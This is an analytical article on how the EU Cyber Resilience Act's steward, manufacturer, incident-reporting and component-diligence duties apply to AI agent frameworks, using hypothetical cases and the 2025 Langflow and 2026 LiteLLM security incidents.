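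The July 2026 guidance lets a company be the manufacturer of one edition of its software and the steward of another, which Fermigier considers unsupported by either the English or the French text. The objection is convincing for the English text but less so for the French. If the two editions are different products, as the Commission assumes, the company is not the manufacturer of the one it supports as a steward. That assumption is weakest when the two editions have almost identical code.

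All the language versions have equal legal force, so a court cannot simply prefer one. Where they diverge, the Court of Justice looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, as it held in *Bouchereau* in 1977. That approach favours allowing a business to hold both roles, since recital 19 includes businesses among the stewards, and most businesses that publish open-source software also sell some software. The literal English reading would also have the odd result that a company could escape a steward's duties for a popular free library by selling an unrelated app.

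### A venture-funded framework company

LangChain gives away its library and sells LangSmith, which large customers could install on their own servers in 2025. LangChain is probably the manufacturer of that installable version. The library is a separate product that LangChain's staff develop and maintain, so the company meets the other elements of the steward definition. It can be the library's steward under both the French text and the guidance. As steward, it would have to report exploited vulnerabilities in the library from December 2027, because its engineers write and release the code.

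If a court followed the literal English wording, LangChain could not be a steward. It would not be the library's manufacturer either, because the library would still not be on the market. Its only duties covering the library would be those it has for any product it builds the library into.

Flowise is more exposed because its free and paid editions are versions of the same software. If a court treated them as one product, Flowise would probably be the manufacturer of both. It would then owe users of the free edition a support period, security updates and a conformity assessment. Such a company can reduce the risk by giving the editions different names and release schedules and recording which functions only the paid edition has.

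### The foundation behind the Model Context Protocol

In December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation. The foundation also took in goose, an agent from the payments company Block that users install on their own computers, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for files that give instructions to coding agents, at the same time.

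The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, in which members pay for a shared purpose and a governing board oversees the spending. Such a fund is not normally a legal person. OpenSSF's guide shows the Linux Foundation's sub-foundations as stewards, but if a sub-foundation is not a legal person, the steward must be the Linux Foundation itself or the company through which it holds the project.

The duties differ among the three projects. AGENTS.md is a convention for writing text files. The CRA defines software as computer code, so the format is not a product and cannot have a steward. The same is true of the protocol's specification, a document describing how agents and tools exchange messages. The protocol's software development kits, which programmers use to build compatible tools, are software, and so is goose. Companies regularly contribute to these projects and build the kits into their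 products, which is enough under recital 19 to show that the kits are intended for commercial activities.

The European Commission's draft gives an example that closely resembles these kits, in which a not-for-profit organisation publishes an open-source development kit, funds its work with membership fees and receives code from its members' employees. The organisation is the steward, and the members are not responsible for the kit's compliance. If the exemption for not-for-profit organisations applies, even offering a paid edition would not make the organisation a manufacturer.

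The foundation must report exploited vulnerabilities in the kits if its own staff manage releases or handle vulnerability reports. It probably has no such duty if employees of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do this work as maintainers while the foundation provides governance and money. Anthropic would have had the duty as steward if it had kept the project and continued developing the kits. The donation may therefore leave nobody obliged to report an exploited vulnerability in a kit itself, although manufacturers that ship the kit in their own products would still have to report it for those products.

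The duty to report incidents depends just as much on these arrangements. The projects keep their code on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, so an attack on GitHub would not clearly affect a system "provided by" the foundation, whereas the theft of signing keys that the foundation generates for the project would. The foundation also has to find out which country's authority supervises it, since it is based in the United States. Heise reports that the ORC WG's white paper leaves the choice of authority open in complex cases.

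### Voluntary security attestations

An integrator choosing between two frameworks can check whether a commercial one has a CE marking, but cannot do this for one with a steward, because stewards may not affix the marking. Article 25 is meant to give integrators something else to rely on. It empowers the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software against all or some of the essential cybersecurity requirements, or against other duties in the CRA.

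Under recital 21, the Commission can create an attestation programme by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, or request a certification scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The developers need not start or pay for an attestation, because integrators, users and public administrations may also do so. Ten companies that build assistants on the same framework could therefore share the cost of one assessment instead of each carrying out its own.

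No attestation programme existed in September 2026, according to Fermigier, and the CRA does not oblige the Commission to create one. The Commission's power to adopt the necessary delegated act runs for five years from 10 December 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The value of an attestation for agent frameworks would depend largely on what it covered. If it assessed a single release, it would soon be out of date for a framework that publishes a new version every week. An assessment of how the project reviews code and handles vulnerabilities would last longer, but an integrator would still have to check the version it actually uses.

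## What must be reported and when the clock starts

Article 14 of the CRA requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. Most flaws that researchers find in agent frameworks are neither. Whether a manufacturer must report a flaw depends on who has exploited it, how good the evidence is and when the manufacturer learned of it.

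### One flaw at three stages

Suppose a company in Lisbon sells a visual agent builder that customers install on their own servers. Agents made with it can read files from a project folder. The code that opens a file does not check whether the requested name points outside that folder, so a name with enough "../" sequences opens any file on the server, including its password file.

Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm a system or the people who use it, so the definition of a vulnerability is very broad. The flaw in the builder meets it from the start, although in version 2.3 only an administrator can enter a file name, and an attacker who had taken over an administrator's account would hardly need the flaw.

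Article 3(41) defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Version 2.4 of the builder adds a web address where other programs can ask an agent to fetch a file, and by default anyone who can reach the server can use it. This makes the faulty code exploitable, although the code itself has not changed. SAFECode, an industry association for software security, suggests judging exploitability by asking whether attackers can reach the vulnerable function in the product as deployed and whether other safeguards stop them. The answers can differ between a customer who keeps the builder behind a firewall and one who opens it to the internet.

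Exploitability hardly matters for reporting, because a successful attack already shows that the flaw was exploitable. It will matter most from December 2027, when manufacturers may no longer place products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market.

Under Article 3(42), the vulnerability counts as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. For the builder, that evidence could be a customer's log showing that a stranger downloaded the password file. A security tester hired by the customer would have had permission. A researcher who tried the flaw on someone else's server to warn the owner would not have had permission, but recital 68 exempts good-faith testing and disclosure. Published attack code shows only that an attack is possible, and a request that the firewall blocked has not exploited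 anything.

One successful attack makes a vulnerability reportable, even if the attack has ended. ENISA's July factsheet describes these vulnerabilities as "currently exploited", which is narrower than the Regulation's "has exploited". A manufacturer that relied on the factsheet might wrongly decide not to report a vulnerability because the attack ended last month.

Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, point out that the reporting duty does not cover silent patching, in which a manufacturer finds and fixes a flaw in its own product without telling anyone. From December 2027 manufacturers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, but they still will not have to report a vulnerability to a CSIRT unless someone has exploited it.

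### Severe incidents

A manufacturer may have to report an incident even if its code has no flaw. The CRA uses the NIS2 Directive's definition of an incident, which is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Under Article 3(44), an incident affects a product's security if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect those four properties of data or functions.

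Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect "sensitive or important" data or functions, or if it has led or could lead to the introduction or execution of malicious code in the product or in a user's systems.

The malicious-code test covers attacks on the way software reaches its users. Recital 68 gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel for security updates. Suppose someone steals the access token the Lisbon company uses to upload releases to a public package repository. The company notices, cancels the token an hour later and finds that the thief uploaded nothing. The theft is probably still a severe incident, because it could have led to malicious code on customers' servers.

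The maker of the office assistant keeps employees' conversations on its own server, which counts as part of the product because it is remote data processing. If an attacker logs in with a stolen staff password and copies the conversations, the maker must report a severe incident under the test for sensitive data, even though its software worked correctly. A break-in at the maker's payroll system would not count unless it also gave the attacker a way into the product.

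Recital 68 describes severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes. The articles are not limited to such attacks, and read literally, they might even cover a break-in at a single customer who had chosen a weak password. The recital supports a narrower reading in that case, which is sensible because manufacturers would otherwise have to report many of their customers' ordinary security failures. The conversation server fits the recital less well, but the articles clearly cover an attack on the product itself.

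Some events belong in both categories, such as an attack that exploits a flaw in the manufacturer's server and copies important data from it. ENISA's glossary to the reporting form requires manufacturers to choose one type per notification, so a careful manufacturer might file one of each.

### The American list of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, on which the Langflow flaw appeared in 2025, seems to record something similar. According to Ruohonen and Timmers, a vulnerability is listed only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code to exploit it, and there are clear instructions for dealing with it.

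The CRA's reporting duty does not depend on a CVE number or a remedy, so the Lisbon company would have to report the flaw in its builder days or weeks before CISA could list it. Ruohonen and Timmers also take CISA's condition about malicious code to exclude attacks that only make a system unavailable. Article 3(42) has no such exclusion, so the duty covers a flaw that attackers use to crash customers' agents.

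In another respect the American list is wider, because it can include a vulnerability after a failed attack. The evidence may come from a honeypot, a decoy system that researchers set up to attract attackers. Under the CRA, the attack must have succeeded. It is unclear whether a successful attack on a honeypot counts, since the owner wants attackers to come in and recital 68 describes a security breach that affects users or other people.

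CISA decides which vulnerabilities go on its list and publishes it, whereas under the CRA the manufacturer decides whether it must report a vulnerability and reports to the authorities in confidence. The list had 1,695 entries on 4 September 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's trade press article *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026). An entry gives an authority a public date to compare with the manufacturer's account, though it does not prove that the manufacturer knew of the exploitation.

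### When a manufacturer becomes aware

The time limits run from when the manufacturer "becomes aware", a term the CRA does not define. Jones Day (2026) reports that, under the July 2026 guidance, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has compromised the product's security.

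European data protection authorities use almost the same test for personal data breaches, and they expect the initial investigation to begin as soon as possible. Authorities enforcing the CRA will probably expect this too, because otherwise a manufacturer could delay the deadline by not reading its security mailbox.

Knowledge can arrive in many ways. SAFECode lists those that the guidance mentions: customer reports, threat intelligence, security researchers, government notifications, telemetry and internal monitoring. The publisher of a framework that runs on other people's servers will usually depend on outsiders. A post on the project's issue tracker in which a user complains that someone hacked their server is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself make the publisher aware. A server log that matches a known flaw comes much closer, and a listing by CISA that names the product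 would be hard to dismiss. (A listing for a component inside the product raises further questions, which depend on how the product uses it.)

Manufacturers have good reason to record how they reached their conclusion. When the reporting platform opened, its form had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, and cyberresilienceact.eu concludes that manufacturers must be able to prove the time from their own records. ComplexDiscovery suggests that the proof will lie in places such as the ticket that logged an alert or the chat in which an engineer wrote that the exploit looked real.

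A manufacturer that knew of active exploitation before 11 September 2026 does not have to report it retrospectively. Jones Day attributes this rule to the July guidance, and ENISA attributes it to the Commission's FAQ. The FAQ had reached version 1.4 by 4 September, according to the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's *CRA FAQ*. However, as ComplexDiscovery notes, Article 14 itself contains no such exemption, so the exemption would not bind a court.

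The exemption depends on whether the publisher knew that the flaw was being exploited, not just that it existed. A framework's publisher that has known about a bug since 2023 but first learns in 2027 that attackers are using it must report the bug. Langflow's publisher would not have to report CVE-2025-3248 now if it knew of the attacks when CISA listed the flaw in 2025.

Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the July guidance a manufacturer must also report exploited vulnerabilities in products it no longer supports, although its duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period. The manufacturer does not have to search its old products for exploited flaws. For a framework with a new release every week, a report of attacks on a version from three years ago can still start the 24-hour clock.

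### From the first message to the final report

The Lisbon company's case could run as follows in January and February 2027:

| Date and time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Friday 15 January, 16:10 | A customer sends a log showing that a stranger downloaded a password file |
| Friday 15 January, 18:30 | An engineer repeats the attack on a test server and gets the same result, so the company is now aware |
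| Saturday 16 January, 18:30 | Early warning due |
| Monday 18 January, 18:30 | Full notification due |
| Tuesday 19 January, 11:00 | The company tells customers how to block the new web address |
| Wednesday 27 January, 10:00 | The company releases version 2.4.1, which corrects the flaw |
| Tuesday 2 February | Final report due, if Tuesday's advice counts as a mitigating measure |
| Wednesday 10 February | Final report due, if only the corrected version counts |

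The 24-hour and 72-hour limits both run from Friday evening and, under the EU's general rules on time limits, include the weekend. They are maximums, because Article 14 requires each report "without undue delay".

ENISA's glossary requires the early warning to include only the type of notification, a title, a short summary, the product's name and affected versions, and the member states where the product is available, if the company knows them. By Monday the company must add a general description of the vulnerability and how attackers exploit it, the measures it has taken, and those that users can take. The final report adds the vulnerability's severity and impact, the date a remedy became available, and any information about the attacker. A CVE number is optional at every stage.

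The due date of the final report is open to interpretation. Article 14(2) gives the manufacturer 14 days from when "a corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and ENISA's glossary treats guidance to users as a possible mitigating measure. On that reading, the 14 days start with the advice to block the web address, eight days before the corrected version comes out. But the final report must describe the security update or other corrective measure, which suggests that the legislators expected a fix to exist by then. The company can avoid the question by filing on 2 February, since it has released version 2.4.1 by that date.

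If the company had neither a workaround nor a fix, no final report would be due. The CSIRT could only ask for an intermediate report on progress. Until December 2027 the CRA does not require the company to repair the flaw, so a case could stay open for a long time. But in the law firm Skadden's briefing *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues expect that having to notify regulators and customers will increase the pressure to fix it.

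Severe incidents have the same limits of 24 and 72 hours. The final report is due one month after the manufacturer submits the 72-hour notification, whether or not the problem is solved. If the company had submitted that notification for the theft of its upload token on Monday 18 January, its final report would be due by 18 February. The early warning for an incident must also indicate whether the manufacturer suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and the final report must give the likely threat or root cause.

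### Informing users

Article 14(8) requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users of the vulnerability or incident. Where necessary, the manufacturer must also tell them what they can do to reduce the risk. Werry and colleagues note that this notice has no fixed deadline or format. If the manufacturer does not inform users in time, the CSIRT may do so.

The Lisbon company can write to its paying customers, but a publisher whose framework anyone can download often doesn't know who runs it, and can do little more than post a security advisory in the repository and mention the problem in the release notes. Attackers also read advisories, so if the fix is not ready, the publisher can explain how to switch off the affected function without describing the exploit, though a skilled reader may still work it out from the code.

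### Which authority receives the report

A manufacturer files its report with the CSIRT of the member state where it has its main establishment, meaning the place where it mostly makes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. If it cannot determine that place, it files in the member state where it has the establishment with the most employees. A company group files only one notification for each exploited vulnerability or incident, even if it has several EU subsidiaries.

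Many agent frameworks come from American companies with no establishment in the EU. ENISA's FAQ gives the order in which such a company looks for its CSIRT:

1. the member state of the authorised representative who acts for most of its products;
2. the member state where the importer places most of them on the market;
3. the member state where the distributor makes most of them available;
4. the member state with the most users of its products.

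A company that offers downloads from its own website may have no representative, importer or distributor, and would then have to estimate where most of its users are. Download figures by country are a rough guide at best, since a single company's automated systems may download a package thousands of times. If the reporting company chooses the wrong CSIRT, the notification may be invalid and need filing again. Once a company has sent a report to a CSIRT chosen by number of users, Article 14(7) lets it send later reports to the same CSIRT.

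ENISA receives the report at the same time as the CSIRT. The CSIRT then passes it to the CSIRTs in the other member states where the product is available, and shares some of the information with market surveillance authorities. For software that anyone can download, Ruohonen and Timmers think it reasonable to assume that every CSIRT in the EU should be notified. The reports do not normally become public.

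### Delaying the spread of a report

The CRA has two separate ways of limiting who sees a report. One lets the CSIRT that first receives the report delay passing it to other CSIRTs on justified cybersecurity grounds. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 (European Commission, 2026) sets out the conditions and requires the CSIRT to tell ENISA immediately that it is delaying the report, why, and when it intends to pass it on. The delay does not restrict ENISA's access to the report.

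ENISA's access is limited only in "particularly exceptional circumstances", which the manufacturer must indicate in its 72-hour notification of an exploited vulnerability. At least one of three conditions must apply: the available information shows exploitation only in the receiving CSIRT's member state, further dissemination would probably harm that state's essential interests, or dissemination would create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk. ENISA then gets only limited information until the CSIRT releases the full notification. Under ENISA's instructions, the manufacturer can only request this limit, and the CSIRT makes the final decision.

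Ruohonen and Timmers thought these conditions loose enough to cover most cases, though they wrote before the Delegated Regulation and treated the conditions as the grounds for delay in general. The condition about a single member state is easy to meet early on. On Monday 18 January the Lisbon company knows of one victim. If that customer is in Portugal, the company can truthfully say it has no evidence of exploitation elsewhere, even if attackers have used the flaw in five other countries. Much will depend on how strictly the CSIRTs read "exceptional".

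### The reporting platform since September

The Single Reporting Platform opened without an application programming interface, so someone at the manufacturer has to enter each report by hand, using an EU Login account with multi-factor authentication. That person can submit up to 20 notifications before the CSIRT has verified that they represent the manufacturer, so a company that has never used the platform can still meet the 24-hour limit. If the platform is down, ENISA advises manufacturers to wait until it works again and then file. A manufacturer may contact its CSIRT in the meantime, but this does not replace the report.

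The platform's deadline counter could cause unnecessary alarm. In the September release, it showed the 72-hour notification as due 48 hours after the early warning, no matter how early the manufacturer had sent it. If the Lisbon company had filed the warning at 20:00 on Friday, the counter would have shown a deadline of 20:00 on Sunday, almost a day too soon. ENISA planned to correct this and to add the missing field for the time the manufacturer became aware.

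ENISA has upgraded the platform at least twice since the launch. Version 1.2.1, installed on 20 October, changed how a manufacturer's main representative invites colleagues as backups. Version 1.3 followed on 4 November. ENISA was still updating the documentation at that point, so some of the September limits may no longer apply. ENISA's page about the platform doesn't give the number of reports filed. The first official overview may come from ENISA's first report on trends, which is due by September 2028, 24 months after reporting began.

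Article 15 lets anyone, including a volunteer maintainer or a researcher, voluntarily report vulnerabilities, cyber threats, incidents and near misses (events that could have become incidents). The platform did not yet support voluntary reports at launch. A voluntary report creates no additional obligations for the person who makes it, but it can start the manufacturer's reporting deadline, because a CSIRT that hears of an exploited vulnerability from an outsider must inform the manufacturer. Addleshaw Goddard recommends that manufacturers consider a voluntary report when they are unsure how to classify an event.

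### Whether exploitation is rare and visible enough

The duty to report only exploited vulnerabilities keeps the number of reports manageable, provided that exploitation is fairly unusual and someone notices it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI agents which find and exploit flaws are making both assumptions false. Once attackers automate their work, every exposed product faces continuous probing, so there could be evidence of exploitation everywhere, or none at all because attacks by agents leave fainter traces of human activity. In either case, the paper concludes, a duty that depends on a rare and distinct event stops working.

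Mayoral-Vilches supports the wider argument with figures on how quickly exploits appear after a vulnerability becomes public. Across 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits from ten sources, the median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about five in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of vulnerabilities with an exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. On these figures, manufacturers have much less time to respond than they once did. The sample includes only vulnerabilities for which an exploit exists, so it cannot show whether exploitation has become common. The figures also don't measure how often victims notice an attack.

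Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because the author works for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents. The paper proposes continuous security checks by such agents and tests the company's defence product on two robots. The paper is also inconsistent about the reporting duty. One passage places the trigger among the rules that "bend" under pressure, while the abstract and a later passage place it among those that break.

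The prediction that exploitation will be everywhere is the weaker half of the argument. Probing does not count as exploitation under Article 3(42), because the attacker has to succeed. A manufacturer also reports each exploited vulnerability only once, so a thousand automated attacks through the same flaw in an agent builder lead to one report. Reports would increase if attackers exploited many more flaws, but the authorities would then have more reason to want those reports. Faster exploitation also makes a warning within 24 hours more useful to other countries' CSIRTs.

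A more serious problem, especially for agent frameworks, is that nobody may notice an attack. Publishers seldom see what happens on customers' servers, and an agent that reads a file for an attacker produces much the same log entry as one that reads it for an employee. Article 14 does not require a manufacturer to look for attacks. A publisher that collects no telemetry and neglects its mailbox may have little to report, while a competitor that monitors its product carefully looks less secure because it reports often.

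Ruohonen and Timmers saw this risk before the duty began. The Regulation requires reliable evidence, and they ask whose evidence counts, since some manufacturers may report too little if they alone decide. They answer that public authorities and security companies run their own monitoring systems, so a manufacturer that stayed silent may later be found to have broken the law. Market surveillance authorities can also carry out coordinated checks, known as sweeps, under Article 60.

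This is a real deterrent to hiding a known attack, though the CRA's fines probably do not apply before December 2027. It does little about manufacturers that never learn of an attack, because the duty starts only with awareness. The CRA's essential requirements should help somewhat from December 2027, since products will have to record and monitor relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. Customers will have better logs to send to the manufacturer. Those logs will help most with ordinary flaws such as the one in the Lisbon builder, where a request for a password file looks wrong to anyone who reads it.

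### Collecting information about unpatched flaws

The other main objection is that a manufacturer may have to describe a vulnerability to ENISA and up to 27 CSIRTs before it has a fix. Anyone who broke into the platform could learn about flaws that can still be exploited, and an official could pass the information to an intelligence service. In an open letter of October 2023, dozens of security experts warned that governments might use the reports for surveillance. Ruohonen and Timmers recall that some companies and member states also feared during the negotiations that sensitive details would spread unnecessarily across Europe. The legislators responded by letting CSIRTs delay sharing the reports.

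Supporters of the duty can point out that manufacturers must report only vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already knows about. Keeping such a vulnerability from the authorities protects nobody from that attacker, and a CSIRT that learns of it can warn hospitals or power companies in its country. The early warning also requires very little technical detail. ENISA's glossary advises manufacturers to keep unnecessary confidential details out of the title, and lets them mark information as sensitive and explain why.

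That reply works better for the 24-hour report than for the full notification due within 72 hours, which has to describe the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit, often before users can install a fix. A flaw that one criminal group has used quietly against a few companies is useful to other groups that have not found it. The danger is greater for open-source software, because a reader with the full source code may need only a sentence such as "the file tool accepts names outside the project folder" to reconstruct the attack.

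The authorities could have had most of the benefit with less information, such as the product's name, the affected versions and a workaround, and received a description of the exploit only after a fix. The CRA comes close to this for ENISA when a manufacturer successfully invokes exceptional circumstances, but the receiving CSIRT still gets the full notification. Manufacturers therefore have to trust the security of the platform and of their national CSIRT. ENISA must notify the CSIRTs network and the Commission of any security incident that affects the platform, but the CRA does not allow a manufacturer to withhold a report because it doubts the platform's security.

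## When the exploited flaw sits in a component

The Lisbon company wrote its faulty file-reading code itself, but more often the flaw is in a framework or tool library that someone else publishes and the company has built into its agent product. Suppose the file-reading code comes from a free tool library that forty companies use in their products. The volunteer in Ghent who maintains the library is the only person who can correct the code for all of them, but is not a manufacturer. Attackers who learn to abuse the library can attack all forty products, whose makers may not know of each other.

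### Whether attackers can reach the code

Article 14(1) requires a manufacturer to report any actively exploited vulnerability contained in its product, no matter who wrote the code. Under section 5.4 of the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* (January 2026 version), the manufacturer of the finished product must report such a flaw even when it comes from a component, and so must the component's manufacturer if the component is itself on the market. If nobody can exploit the flaw in the finished product, the product's manufacturer does not have to report it.

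An earlier answer in the FAQ, about repairs, gives the example of a Wi-Fi router whose firmware includes a library with a memory error but never calls the library's functions. The maker may document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release.

This check is harder for agent products. In most programs, the programmer's code names the functions it calls, so a scanner can trace whether any of those calls lead to the vulnerable function. An agent framework gives the model a list of tools and runs whichever tool the model's output names. The Lisbon company's own code may never call the library's file-reading function, but attackers may be able to reach the function as soon as it is on that list. A framework may also include dozens of tools that the company never offers to the model, and attackers usually can't reach flaws in those.

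Black Duck, which sells software for tracking components, suggests checking whether the affected version is present, whether the vulnerable function is enabled, whether an attacker can reach it and whether anything isolates it. It also advises manufacturers to document a decision not to report as thoroughly as a decision to report, recording the time, the evidence and who made the decision. The manufacturer's list of enabled tools would be useful evidence.

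### Whether the attack has to hit the integrator's own product

If all forty products contain a reachable copy of the flaw but the only known attack hit one of them, the other thirty-nine companies probably have to report too, on a literal reading of Article 3(42). Their products contain the vulnerability, and the article requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it "in a system", without specifying whose.

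Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, Addleshaw Goddard reports, a manufacturer must report a component flaw only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. SAFECode includes the same condition in its questions for manufacturers. Recital 68 supports this reading, because it describes a breach that results from a flaw in one of the manufacturer's own products.

Under the European Commission's reading, the authorities avoid thirty-nine nearly identical reports, but they also lack information that is most useful before attackers reach the other thirty-nine products. According to the Commission's FAQ, reports about components help the authorities judge how widely an exploited flaw has spread through the market. A company that follows the guidance is unlikely to have trouble with a market surveillance authority, but a court might instead follow the wording of the article.

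### Many reports or none

If attackers exploit the library in twelve of the forty products, twelve companies must report the same flaw. Nothing in the CRA lets one company's report count for another's. Each report has its own deadlines and product name, and may go to a different country's CSIRT. The reports will also differ because a workaround that suits one product may break another.

The volunteer in Ghent does not have to report the flaw, because an individual who does not monetise the library is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. A manufacturer that traces an exploited flaw to the library may still ask the volunteer for help, as OpenSSF tells projects in its guide to the September deadline. If a company supported the library and its engineers worked on the code, it would have to report as a steward from December 2027.

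The flaw may also trigger no mandatory reports under the CRA, even if hundreds of servers are compromised. This could happen if attackers exploit only copies that people downloaded directly from the project. The library has no manufacturer, and under the guidance no integrator has to report because nobody has attacked its product. A hospital among the victims might have to report under the NIS2 Directive, but only as an incident in its own systems.

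### Choosing components and keeping an inventory

An integrator's duties for the components themselves start on 11 December 2027. Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires integrators to exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise the product's security. This duty covers open-source components that nobody has placed on the market. Recital 34 suggests checking for a CE marking, reviewing the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running additional tests. The FAQ also suggests checking the component's support period and isolating high-risk components.

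The volunteer's library has no CE marking and no promised support period. A clean record in the databases may only mean that nobody has examined the library. The Lisbon company can still use it, and Orrick reports that integrating a component does not make a manufacturer responsible for that component's compliance. But the finished product must meet the essential requirements. The company could run the file tool in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that contains only the project folder, so that an attacker who got past the library's checks would find no password file to open.

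Participants at a workshop in Prague asked what a manufacturer should do when a component has only one maintainer, or when its product includes an old version of a well-maintained component (OpenSSF, 2026). The CRA has no specific rule for either case. The diligence required depends on the risk, so a tool that runs commands on a customer's server requires more diligence than one that converts dates.

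A company needs an inventory of its product's components to find out quickly whether the product contains a flawed library. From December 2027 the CRA requires manufacturers to have one, called a software bill of materials, in a commonly used, machine-readable format. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly. The manufacturer does not have to publish it, but market surveillance authorities can ask for it.

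That minimum is low for agent products. An assistant may depend directly on one framework, which brings in dozens of packages that have dependencies of their own. A manufacturer whose inventory stops at the framework would comply and still not know whether its product contains the Ghent library. Even a complete inventory shows only that a component is present. Manufacturers can add a statement in the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format, which records whether a particular flaw affects the product.

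### Telling the maintainer and sharing the fix

Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with it in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation.

The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* from March limits the duty to the version the manufacturer uses and to flaws in the component itself. If a framework's documentation warns developers to run its code-execution tool only in a sandbox, and an integrator leaves out the sandbox, the resulting flaw is in the integrator's product, so the integrator has no duty to report it to the framework's maintainers. The draft still encourages manufacturers to tell maintainers about unexpected behaviour discovered this way.

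OSADL (2026) objected that the article, read literally, requires manufacturers to report flaws that the project already knows about, and called this illogical. The final guidance largely removes the problem. Addleshaw Goddard reports that a manufacturer does not have to tell the maintainer about a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer. A public advisory should be enough confirmation. But while the maintainer is still working on a fix in private, other integrators cannot confirm that the maintainer knows without asking.

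Another exception covers a manufacturer that has made its own copy of a component (a fork) and no longer relies on the original project for new versions or security fixes. Under the March draft, a manufacturer that regularly synchronises its fork with the original does not qualify.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission expected manufacturers to share fixes in a form such as a merge request, a proposed change that the maintainer can test and accept. On many public repositories, anyone can read a merge request, including attackers who have not yet found the flaw. The Cybersecurity Coalition reports that the final guidance allows more flexible methods, including established coordinated disclosure processes. The draft does not require the maintainer to accept the manufacturer's fix, or the manufacturer to adopt the maintainer's fix.

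Some manufacturers do not share their fixes because, according to OpenSSF, they worry about revealing which components they use. From December 2027, withholding a fix that changes the component's code will generally breach Article 13(6).

The Lisbon company must tell ENISA and a CSIRT about an exploited flaw within 24 hours, but its duty under the CRA to tell the volunteer who can correct the flaw does not start until 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Most companies will probably contact the maintainer before then anyway, because they need the fix. Section 5.4 of the FAQ mentions the duty to inform the maintainer without giving its start date, so readers could easily assume that it already applies.

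The gap will last longer for older products. The reporting duty already covers products placed on the market before that date, but the CRA's general requirements will cover them only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. According to the FAQ, a manufacturer must still submit the report even if it cannot investigate the flaw in such a product, for instance because it can no longer rebuild the old code.

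### Langflow in 2025

CVE-2025-3248, the flaw that let strangers run code on Langflow servers, affected all versions before 1.3.0 and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. DataStax, the database company that owned Langflow at the time, released the corrected version on 31 March 2025. Horizon3.ai published its analysis on 9 April, when around 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May. In June, the security company Trend Micro described attackers using it to install Flodrix, malware that uses infected servers to attack other systems.

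All this happened before the reporting duty existed. If the CRA had applied in full, nobody would have had to report on 9 April merely because a working attack was public. DataStax gave Langflow away under the MIT licence, and the hosted version it offered is not a product, so it was probably a steward whose engineers worked on the code. If DataStax first learned of the attacks from CISA's listing on 5 May, its early warning would have been due on 6 May and its full notification on 8 May. Under the rules in force in autumn 2026, DataStax would have had nothing to report as a steward.

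The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. Here that would have been 14 April, three weeks before the listing, and a deadline can hardly expire before the duty to report begins. But Article 14(2) waives the final report if the reporter has already provided the relevant information, so DataStax could have included that information in the notification of 8 May.

An integrator's duties would have depended on how it used Langflow. Suppose a company sold a data-analysis product that included the complete Langflow 1.2 server, and on 12 May it concluded from a customer's log that attackers had used the flaw. Its early warning would have been due on 13 May and its full notification on 15 May. On the literal reading of Article 3(42), both deadlines could have started running a week earlier, once the company knew of CISA's listing and had confirmed that attackers could reach the flaw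 in its product.

Another company might have used Langflow's web interface only to design its agents, then shipped the agents with the part of Langflow that runs them. It would have had nothing to report, because its product did not include the vulnerable interface. If it had shipped the interface behind its own login page, its duty to report would be less clear. Strangers could no longer reach the flaw, but anyone with a stolen password might, and the company would have to check whether someone had.

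If an integrator first learns in December 2026 that attackers exploited the flaw in its product, perhaps because a customer has just examined an old server, it still has to report the flaw.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call models from many suppliers through one interface. Agent frameworks, including CrewAI, have used it, and in early 2026 it had roughly three million downloads a day. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. These versions searched the computers they were installed on for passwords and access keys and sent what they found to the attacker. PyPI blocked the package within hours. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, suspected that the attacker had stolen its publishing credentials through a compromised version of Trivy,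 a security scanner that BerriAI used in its build process.

Attackers did not exploit a programming error in LiteLLM's code. The malicious code fits more naturally under the malicious-code test for severe incidents, though one could call it a "weakness" of the package.

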